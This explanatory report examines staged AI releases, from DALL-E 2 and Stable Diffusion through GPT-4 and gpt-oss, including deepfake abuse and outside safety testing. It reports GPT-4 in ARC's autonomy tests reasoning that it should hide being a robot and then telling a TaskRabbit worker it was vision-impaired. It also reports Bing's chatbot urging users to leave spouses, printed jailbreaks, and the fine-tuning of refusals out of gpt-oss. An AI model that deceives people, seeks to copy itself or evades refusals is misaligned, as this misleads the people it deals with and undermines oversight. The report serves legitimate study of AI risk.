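OpenAI published one set of figures on misuse, in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022), about six weeks after launch. Users had made more than 3 million images by then. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, or fewer than 1.5 for every 10,000 images downloaded or shared. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image they made, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed violations. OpenAI closed the accounts involved.

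The rate leaves out images that users made but neither downloaded nor shared, and violations that OpenAI failed to flag. The users were also unusual, because OpenAI had chosen the first of them and they knew that it was watching and could remove them. The rate shows that invited users mostly followed the rules, which was a reasonable basis for inviting a few more, but it is poor evidence of how a million members of the public would behave. When OpenAI opened sign-up in September, it had 1.5 million users making 2 million images a day, and it said that its filters had become more robust. It gave no new violation rate, so outsiders could not tell whether the early rate had held.

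The safeguards seem to have worked against the worst use, largely because OpenAI hosted the model and so kept control of the filters. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that researchers later got some sexual content out of DALL-E 2, but know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

OpenAI also applied these lessons to DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes data filtering that extends DALL-E 2's, with looser broad filters and tighter ones for particular kinds of image. This let OpenAI train on more data and reduced the bias against pictures of women.

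### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a start-up, had a comparable model ready that summer. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported more than 10,000 beta testers making 1.7 million images a day. Around 10 August the company gave the weights to approved researchers, who numbered just over a thousand according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The model could run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

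The weights leaked before the public release, which by Solaiman's count came 12 days after the first hosted access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the first abuse to 17 August, when users of the anonymous message board 4chan were making pornographic pictures of celebrities. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, called the leak "unfortunate", according to Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022).

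Stability AI published the weights for everyone on 22 August, as it had planned. Going by the database's date for the leak, people without approval got the model about five days early. The leak showed that a thousand approved recipients are too many to keep a file private, but the later harm came almost entirely from the decision to publish.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards, a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use and a classifier that removed unwanted images by default, with settings users could "readily" adjust. Users could also switch the classifier off. Most of DALL-E 2's safeguards depended on OpenAI's servers and had no equivalent in a model that people ran on their own computers.

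| DALL-E 2 safeguard | In a downloadable model |
|---|---|
| Explicit pictures removed before training | Carries over, though users can train the ability back in |
| Blocked requests | Users can remove the block |
| Checks on finished images | Users can switch them off |
| Rejected uploads of realistic faces | Users can remove the check |
| Monitoring and account closures | The developer sees nothing and there are no accounts |
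| Later fixes | Reach only people who choose the new version |

Stability AI could have adopted the safeguard of filtering its training data, but largely did not. Kamachee and colleagues write that the first versions of its model were trained on LAION-5B, a weakly curated web collection that contained a substantial amount of pornography and some images of child sexual abuse. They also found no public report that Stability AI had tested for sexual images of real people. Its testers made about as many pictures in two days as OpenAI's early users had made in six weeks, but making that many pictures does little to reveal a problem unless someone is looking for it.

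Stability AI later cleaned the training data. In November 2022, Meyer reported in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that version 2 made sexual and celebrity images harder to produce, partly because of this cleaning. People who wanted such images kept using version 1. Safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum reported that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had disappeared from Hugging Face, seemingly in response to their questions to companies about its role in images of child abuse. In 2025, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, in *Deepfakes on Demand*, still counted more than 3 million monthly downloads of version 1.5 on Hugging Face, so someone had evidently uploaded it again.

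### Sexual images made without consent

People had made fake sexual pictures of others before 2022, with photo editors and earlier AI tools, but doing so took skill or gave poor results. Stable Diffusion produced good likenesses mainly of celebrities, who were in its training data. In September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's release, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach an image model a new face from three to five photographs. After that, anyone with a few pictures online could be a target. Other people packaged the tools into websites and apps that required no skill.

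Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants intended to depict identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. In a sample of 2,000, 96% depicted women. Many had descriptions that signalled sexual use, against the site's rules. The researchers did not generate images with the variants and could not tell how many images other people had made. They also missed anything people shared privately.

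The main US hotline for child exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues. That count includes other abuses, such as AI-written grooming guides, and does not identify which model was used. The case for blaming Stable Diffusion is that people built the tools on it and on a few other open-weight models. A different company released one of those models, Flux, in August 2024, and people made deepfake variants at a faster rate after that. If Stability AI had never published its model, another developer might have supplied a base for the same tools, though probably later.

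Cleanup has been slow and partial. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, it deleted at least 50,000 of them, but 404 Media found copies on Hugging Face. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) recorded a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on 4chan two months after the ban, and suggests that some users had moved from Civitai. In July 2026, AI Forensics reported that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face made fake nudes without any attempt to bypass safeguards, according to an automatically written entry in the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

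### Did OpenAI's caution help anyone else?

In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argue that OpenAI shares the responsibility. They praise OpenAI's safeguards and say they knew of no clear case of anyone using DALL-E 2 to make particularly offensive images. But OpenAI had also shown that such a model was possible and described much of its method in a paper. Less than five months later, Stability AI, which had not agreed to any of OpenAI's rules, published a comparable model. They argue that restricting access to a model does little if the developer also explains how to build one.

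Stability AI credited DALL-E 2 among its influences, which supports Casper and colleagues. But it also credited Google's Imagen and, above all, earlier research by a group in Munich and the company Runway, whose members led the project. OpenAI had published the diffusion methods behind DALL-E 2 in 2021. If OpenAI had been more secretive, Stability AI might have raised money more slowly or been less ambitious, but the people who built Stable Diffusion already had most of the technique. Casper and colleagues concede that image generators open to this abuse were probably inevitable, but object to how soon they came.

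Stable Diffusion was public for five weeks before DALL-E 2 opened to everyone. OpenAI's delay gave the people most at risk no usable defence, and nobody outside the company gained a way to find fake images or get them taken down. Casper and colleagues described police telling victims to "go offline". Website operators and legislators could have used the spring and summer to prepare for a model without filters, but OpenAI's safety work dealt with its own model. Reddit banned several forums for AI pornography only after people had begun posting there.

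### Voice Engine

Two years later, OpenAI tried to benefit the public when it held back a model that copies voices. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024, described Voice Engine, which can read any text aloud in a person's voice after hearing 15 seconds of it. OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022, was already using it for the preset voices in ChatGPT, and had begun private tests with partners in late 2023. In the announcement, it said it was not releasing the cloning tool widely because of the risk of misuse, especially in an election year.

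The partners tried Voice Engine for several useful purposes. Age of Learning, an education company, produced voice-overs for children's lessons. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice, and Dimagi gave feedback to community health workers in their own languages. Livox offered distinctive voices to people who cannot speak. Doctors in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young woman who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project.

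Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI watermarked the audio to make it traceable and monitored how partners used the tool. These measures covered Voice Engine's own output. The announcement included no figures on attempted fraud, and the published trials focused on the tool's useful applications.

OpenAI urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. It also called for public education, rules to protect people's voices and better ways of tracing the origin of recordings. Banks could act on this advice without access to Voice Engine.

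But the warning came in March 2024, more than a year after the start-up ElevenLabs put voice cloning on sale in January 2023. 4chan users abused the tool within weeks, and that February a Vice journalist used it to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. PlayHT, Resemble AI and others also sold cloning tools. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. OpenAI had a working model in late 2022, and if it had warned the banks then, they would have had at least a little time to prepare.

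Some banks kept voice checks anyway. In November 2024 a BBC reporter used a clone of her own voice to pass the checks at Santander and Halifax. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints. Other banks may have dropped the method, but it would be hard to attribute that to OpenAI's advice rather than to the many public demonstrations of voice cloning.

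Withholding Voice Engine kept one more voice-cloning tool, possibly a very good one, off the market. But Consumer Reports found in March 2025 that four of six competing products had no meaningful technical check that a speaker had agreed to the cloning, so fraudsters had little need for OpenAI's. Voice Engine was still in limited testing a year after its preview. In late 2025 OpenAI began letting selected business customers create custom voices from a short recording, with the speaker's recorded consent. This gave them much the same capability, whether or not it runs on Voice Engine. The status of the original product in 2026 is unclear.

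The kind of misuse OpenAI had feared in an election year still occurred. According to the AI Incident Database, researchers said in September 2026 that a Russia-linked network had used cloned celebrity voices in a campaign against Democratic candidates for the US Senate. The entry does not connect the voices to OpenAI.

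## GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI kept quiet about GPT-4 until its release, whereas it had announced GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 when it began holding them back. It finished training GPT-4, a language model, in August 2022. On 30 November it launched ChatGPT with an older and much weaker model, GPT-3.5, and on 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4 to ChatGPT subscribers. On a simulated US bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

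The main record of this period is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, where the company wrote that it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. People who quoted the card at its release gave the figure as eight months, so OpenAI seems to have revised it. Early August to mid-March is a little over seven months. OpenAI had also tested some earlier versions before training ended.

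| Date | Who could use GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI's staff, who begin recruiting outside experts |
| Late 2022 | Some users of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India, without knowing it |
| February 2023 | People Microsoft admits to a preview of its new Bing |
| 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT subscribers, and developers from a waiting list |
| September 2023 | ChatGPT subscribers can also give it pictures |

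### An unfinished product

OpenAI trains its GPT models in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word, as GPT-2 did. OpenAI then fine-tunes it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. "Finished training" in August almost certainly means the end of the first stage, because the second went on throughout the interval. After the first stage, a model continues text rather than answering questions, and OpenAI found that even expert testers struggled to get the behaviour they were looking for from it.

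In August 2022, OpenAI did not yet have a finished chatbot. The GPT-4 system card compares two later versions: GPT-4-early, which was trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards, and GPT-4-launch, which had the full safety training. A less cautious company could have sold the early version, but OpenAI did not say when that version was ready.

### The outside experts

In August OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to red-team the model, eventually engaging more than 50. Their fields included fairness, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions first, then versions with some safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of choosing them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

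To test whether GPT-4 would help a person build a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon, some testers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. However, many answers, especially the long ones, were too vague or inaccurate to use. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was GPT-4's help in finding public information that is hard to locate, and that people without scientific training would benefit most. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or testers, so the evidence for the time saved is largely anecdotal.

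GPT-4 was more capable when testers connected it to other software. OpenAI wrote that its weapons testers could not get the model to devise new biochemical substances. But Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told reporters that he had used it to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, with plug-ins that supplied sources such as scientific papers, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). In a similar experiment described in the system card, a tester connected GPT-4 to search tools, a chemical catalogue and a chemical synthesis planner. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, it found alternatives that were on sale. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home.

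The cybersecurity experts found less to worry about. GPT-4 could explain flaws in short programs but was poor at writing exploits for them, and existing tools were better at finding new flaws. It could write a realistic phishing email if someone gave it background on the target.

In one published example, an expert got an early version of GPT-4 to explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home. In response, OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the launch version refused the same request.

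### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became a separate organisation called METR. The team wanted to know whether a program built on GPT-4, given a rented server and a little money, could survive without human help, earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down.

The researchers ran GPT-4 in a simple loop. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a step, such as a piece of code or a job for another copy of itself. The researchers ran the step and returned the result, and the model proposed the next one. If a step could hurt someone, they simulated the result, according to METR's description of its early method. For example, an email to a stranger went to a researcher, who replied from a script.

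The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In the best-known test, GPT-4 needed a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned in writing that it should conceal this and make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. ARC nevertheless found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

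ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and sometimes solved problems better. Weaknesses in these areas were among those that had limited the earlier versions. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model for its tasks. OpenAI did not say how long ARC's access lasted. The researchers worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave them no right to publish their findings independently, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the launch. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could judge it reliably, but launched it without that test.

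The group published a full account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), nine months after the launch. They built four simple agents from language models and tools and gave them 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. This supports the March verdict, but the account came too late to inform the release decision.

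### Training the model to refuse

OpenAI's main method for changing GPT-4's behaviour was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write good answers and rank the model's attempts. A second program learns from the rankings to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well with it. This made GPT-4 safer, but it still gave bad answers where OpenAI's instructions to the human trainers were vague, and it started to refuse harmless requests. An early version, for example, would not suggest where to buy cheap cigarettes.

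OpenAI then used a copy of GPT-4 to grade the model's answers. The copy received a request, an answer and a set of written rules, and sorted the answer into a category, such as a plain refusal, a rambling refusal, a harmful answer or a safe and useful one. During training, GPT-4 earned a reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar acceptable ones, so that GPT-4 could learn to tell them apart. Further training data came from people who were paid to get around the refusals.

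Most of the requests in this training came from users of OpenAI's existing products who had agreed to share them. OpenAI needed both its public products and its private tests to make GPT-4 safer, which supports its practice of releasing weaker models first and learning from them.

OpenAI also trained misuse classifiers for new kinds of harm and added them to its monitoring. Its reviewers could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly broke the rules. OpenAI used GPT-4 to help define the categories and label examples, so it could build classifiers for new subjects faster. It had also filtered some erotic text out of the training data, but it had to do that before August.

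### Before and after

| Measure | GPT-4 at launch | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to requests that OpenAI does not allow | 82% fewer | GPT-3.5 |
| Sensitive requests, such as medical advice, handled according to policy | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text when continuing snippets from the web | 0.73% of the time | 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
| Accuracy on questions that invite a common false answer | About 60% | About 30% for an earlier version |
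| Answers that human raters preferred | On 70.2% of prompts | GPT-3.5 |

The 82% is a relative fall. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40 out of 100 forbidden requests, for example, GPT-4 would have answered about seven.

Most of these comparisons are with GPT-3.5, which the public already had. They suggest that people who switched to GPT-4 got fewer harmful answers, at least on OpenAI's tests. They can't show how much safer GPT-4 became during the delay, because that would require running the same tests on it before and after its safety training. In the table, only the test of common falsehoods uses an earlier version of GPT-4 as its baseline. OpenAI also printed answers from the early and launch versions side by side, and the contrast is striking, but it acknowledged picking the examples by hand. OpenAI ran all of the tests itself, mostly in English.

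Fine-tuning made GPT-4 better at avoiding falsehoods, but its confidence in an answer became a less accurate guide to its chance of being right. On a set of exam questions, OpenAI measured an average gap between the two of 0.7 percentage points before fine-tuning and 7.4 points after.

### The forecast about a race

OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would push other companies to hurry, lower their safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. It gave this "acceleration risk" as one reason for the six months of safety work. To study the risk, the company recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch date, publicity and sales method would affect measurable signs of a race. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

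OpenAI launched without the further six-month delay and gave no reason for rejecting it. It did explain its doubts about quiet publicity, writing that recent launches had shown the limits of that approach when people can try a new ability for themselves. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a research preview and which quickly became famous. OpenAI called the forecasting method experimental and did not publish the forecasters' questions or how large a reduction they predicted.

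A later launch of GPT-4 would have postponed competitors' response if they were waiting to see what OpenAI could do, but it would only have helped them catch up if they were already working as fast as they could. ChatGPT had probably set off much of the response before GPT-4 launched. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It released Claude on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

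No competitor offered a model clearly as good as GPT-4 until early 2024. In hindsight, OpenAI could probably have delayed the release by six months, to September 2023, without losing its technical lead, though it would have lost revenue and attention. Its earlier models had faced competition sooner: students had copied GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it, and Stable Diffusion was public before DALL-E 2. In March 2023, OpenAI could not have been sure that it would keep its lead, and Microsoft was already giving the public an early version of GPT-4.

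### Bing users had it first

In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, introduced a new version of Bing with a chatbot. Microsoft (2023) later listed GPT-4 among the technologies behind it, but the company did not disclose this at first. On 14 March it confirmed that anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version of GPT-4 customised for search (Virtualization Review, *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'*, 2023). GeekWire reported that many people had already assumed that Bing was using GPT-4.

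Bing's chatbot sometimes insisted to these early users that wrong information was correct, and tried to persuade users to leave their spouses (Fortune, 2023). This tended to happen in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each chat to five turns. OpenAI was still working on safeguards and ran its internal red-team test of the launch version on 10 March, so people using Bing in February probably lacked some of the protections described in the system card.

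Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft had publicly tested the chatbot, under the name Sidney, in November 2022, and that it had shown similar faults. The trial gave Microsoft a warning and a chance to fix them, but the chatbot it launched three months later had similar ones.

### The safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures Microsoft dates to 2021. The board was to review powerful models before their first release or their use in another product, and Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

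Microsoft ran the test in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet relaying an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's own board of directors, learned of the test informally after a meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but confirmed that it had after the investigation appeared.

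People involved also dispute what the safety board approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved one. Gizmodo, drawing on the New Yorker, reports more broadly that Altman assured the directors a safety panel had approved GPT-4, and that this proved to be a misrepresentation when one of them asked for the paperwork. According to Fortune (2024), Toner has said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times.

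Much of this account comes from directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, days before he returned, so it gives one side of a bitter dispute. The evidence that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India is stronger, because Microsoft confirmed the test after first denying it. The safety board was formally set up with a clear purpose, but it could not stop Microsoft, the more impatient of the two companies, from giving the model to the public.

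### How much of this was a delay?

OpenAI spent much of the interval training the model to follow instructions, invent fewer facts and refuse fewer harmless requests, work that any company selling a chatbot would do. The same training that stopped GPT-4 from explaining how to build a bomb also got it to answer a question about cheap cigarettes, so the months can't be neatly divided between safety and product development. The expert red-teaming, ARC's tests, the forecasting and the system card went beyond ordinary product work, but they happened alongside it, and OpenAI did not identify any period when it was holding back a finished model.

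A few months is therefore a more realistic estimate of GPT-4's delay than six months. The product that Microsoft tested in India suggests that OpenAI had a usable version by late 2022, and OpenAI could probably have launched a cruder chatbot a few months earlier than it did. The delay was shorter still for Bing users.

OpenAI held back GPT-4's ability to interpret pictures. It left that ability out of its March safety assessment and did not offer it to ChatGPT subscribers until September, with a separate system card. It also kept the model's size, hardware and training methods secret, citing competition and safety. Critics of DALL-E 2 had complained that OpenAI restricted the model while explaining how to build one, and OpenAI gave no such explanation for GPT-4. As a result, outside researchers could not examine how OpenAI had built the model they were trying to assess.

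OpenAI could have done most of the safety work after release, as with any hosted model, but not the work on weapons. If an early public version had told someone how to make a dangerous chemical, OpenAI could have blocked later requests, but that person would already have had the instructions.

### What defenders received

Before launch, OpenAI's preparations gave almost nothing to use to the schools that would soon be marking essays by GPT-4, the banks that would be dealing with its phishing emails, or the social networks that would be carrying its posts. Outside OpenAI and Microsoft, only testers and a group of launch partners had early access, and the partners were mostly companies building products. Khan Academy, for example, was making a tutor, and Morgan Stanley was making a tool for searching its own research. The payments company Stripe was a partial exception because one of the uses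 it explored was fighting fraud on its own platform.

On launch day OpenAI published the system card, a long description of the risks, and released Evals, free software for testing language models. It already let developers use some of its classifiers to filter their own products. These were useful to people building with GPT-4, but a headteacher or a bank's fraud department could do little with them.

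OpenAI could have warned such people well before March. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and accurately predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. Toner argues that better forecasting lengthens the adaptation buffer. This kind of forecasting was useful, but it predicted test scores rather than harms, and OpenAI noted that some abilities did not follow the trend. It published the predictions only when it launched the model.

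Aviv Ovadya, one of the red-teamers, concluded from the experience that "red teaming alone is not enough", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. He proposed adding "violet teaming", in which people identify how a model could damage an institution and then use the same model to build that institution's defences. OpenAI's testers looked for faults so that the company could fix GPT-4, while violet teaming would have used some of the seven months to help the people GPT-4 could harm prepare for its release.

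### Jailbreaks and later misuse

On launch day, OpenAI printed working jailbreaks in the system card. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model ignores its safety training. One of the examples exploited the system message, the text in which a software developer tells a model what role to play. Users were soon sharing other jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards. The safeguards were also weaker outside ordinary English. In a later edition of the card, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 would sometimes produce a picture for a request in Morse code that it refused in plain English.

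Most of the misuse later reported was of the kind the testers had expected. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that they had closed accounts linked to five hacking groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The hackers had used OpenAI's services to research targets, translate documents, fix code and draft phishing text. OpenAI said this was consistent with its red team's finding that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited help beyond what existing tools offered. The covert influence operations it reported that May had also gained little from its models. OpenAI could see such activity only on its own service and chose which cases to publish, so the true amount of misuse was higher.

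### Testing time since 2023

GPT-4's outside experts had up to six months with the model, and few later testers have had as long. In April 2025, people involved in testing told reporters that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model. METR had about three weeks. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities surfaced only after two months of testing. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible up to a point. Software can run thousands of known questions on each new version overnight, but it is less likely to do what White did, which was to connect the model to tools and see what a chemist could do with it.

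Outside testing has also become more regular. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one assessment in partnership with developers in 2023, covering GPT-4 and Claude together, and at least seven since then. Some came out on the day the model was released, as with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5. Others came out after the public had been using the model for months.

By 2025 and 2026 METR was also checking developers' evidence and internal controls. It reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test its open-weight model gpt-oss, and Anthropic's own reports on the risk that its models might sabotage work. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. This work can reveal more than a few rushed days with a finished model, and it doesn't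 have to fit into the weeks before a launch. But it may finish too late to affect the launch. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the month after Anthropic released the model.

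## gpt-oss, July and August 2025

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish a language model's weights for the first time since GPT-2. It had planned to release them in June, but that month Sam Altman postponed the release by at least a month because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). He was referring to a research result, not safety.

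On 12 July, days before the new launch date, Altman announced a second delay. This time he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). He wrote that once the weights were out, "they can’t be pulled back" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*, 2025, quotes the post in full). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 24 days after the announcement and about three weeks after the planned launch. It came in two versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters.

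### What OpenAI had done before 12 July

On release day OpenAI also published its main safety research on the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described deliberately making a dangerous version of gpt-oss to see what an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI did not publish a timetable showing whether this work was done during the 24-day delay, but a few details help to date it.

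| Work | Evidence of its date | Before the announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting hacking challenges | The researchers consulted two sources on 16 May | Yes |
| First trial of the method, on an older model, o4-mini | OpenAI showed the results to reviewers in an early draft | Probably |
| Outside biology tests of the altered gpt-oss | Finished before Kimi K2 came out, in the week of the announcement | Almost certainly |
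| Comparison with Kimi K2 | Had to wait for that model | No |
| Comparison with Qwen3 Thinking | Alibaba released that model later in July | No |
| Changes that reviewers asked for | Finished by 5 August | Unclear |

The third row is the most informative. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, finished testing the altered gpt-oss before the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* places that release in the same week as Altman's post. OpenAI therefore already had a dangerous version of its model, and an outside assessment of it, when Altman said more tests were needed.

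The reviewers' changes could have come before or after the announcement. OpenAI told reviewers to suggest only changes it could make in 14 working days, which would just fit in the 16 working days between the announcement and the release. But it had shown them results from o4-mini, which suggests that it consulted them early. The delay can safely be credited with the comparisons against two new rivals, and perhaps with some repeated tests and redrafting. OpenAI may also have run tests it never published.

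### A dangerous version of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. A determined attacker can train the refusals away, so those rates are of little use in judging what such an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

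OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it scored as well as before on general tests. The researchers then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three categories in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. They left out the third, AI that speeds up AI research, because they thought gpt-oss was too far below the danger level for extra training to matter.

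Under the framework, a capability is "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving a novice enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 to be below High, so an altered gpt-oss that fell short of o3 should be below High too. The researchers also compared the altered model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether the release would give attackers anything new.

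| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | Too close to all three to separate |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Clearly higher |
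| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
| Professional-level hacking contests | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The altered model improved considerably in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it was still poor at practical laboratory work. The ProtocolQA test describes a common laboratory procedure with a serious mistake in it and asks how to fix the result. The median scientist with a PhD scored 42%, and no model matched that, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

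The extra hacking training achieved little. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed for other reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising ideas. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve three quarters of the professional challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

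Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. The clearest gain was on TroubleshootingBench, where even the unaltered gpt-oss outscored the other open models.

### How much the tests could show

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned, worst-case version of gpt-oss with other open models that it had not fine-tuned. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so the comparison erred on the side of caution.

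By contrast, the comparison with o3 may understate the risk. If a real attacker could get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, the model was closer to High than it looked, and the researchers listed several reasons this might be true. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, while other researchers had gotten better results by having several copies of a model share the work. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and nobody tried to make anything in a laboratory. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points, which is more than some of the gaps in the table.

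OpenAI had also tried to weaken the model before release by roughly halving several sets of biology data used in its training. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount. The filtering seems to have made the model little safer, though an attacker may also gain little by putting the data back.

### METR's review

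Three outside parties, SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, commented on the method before release. METR, whose team had tested GPT-4 when the team was still part of ARC, published its own account in October 2025.

METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of o4-mini's answers after malicious fine-tuning. Its reviewers also met with the researchers for an hour. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether it should publish the weights, and METR did not assess gpt-oss's abilities as a whole.

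METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own table lists eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. The o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so the judgement that o3 was below High seemed to depend heavily on this one. OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' scores, so it corrected the test and reran all the models. In response to the reviewers, it also added a new test of the same skill, using procedures that were not available online. o3 scored below the experts on that test too, which further supported the judgement.

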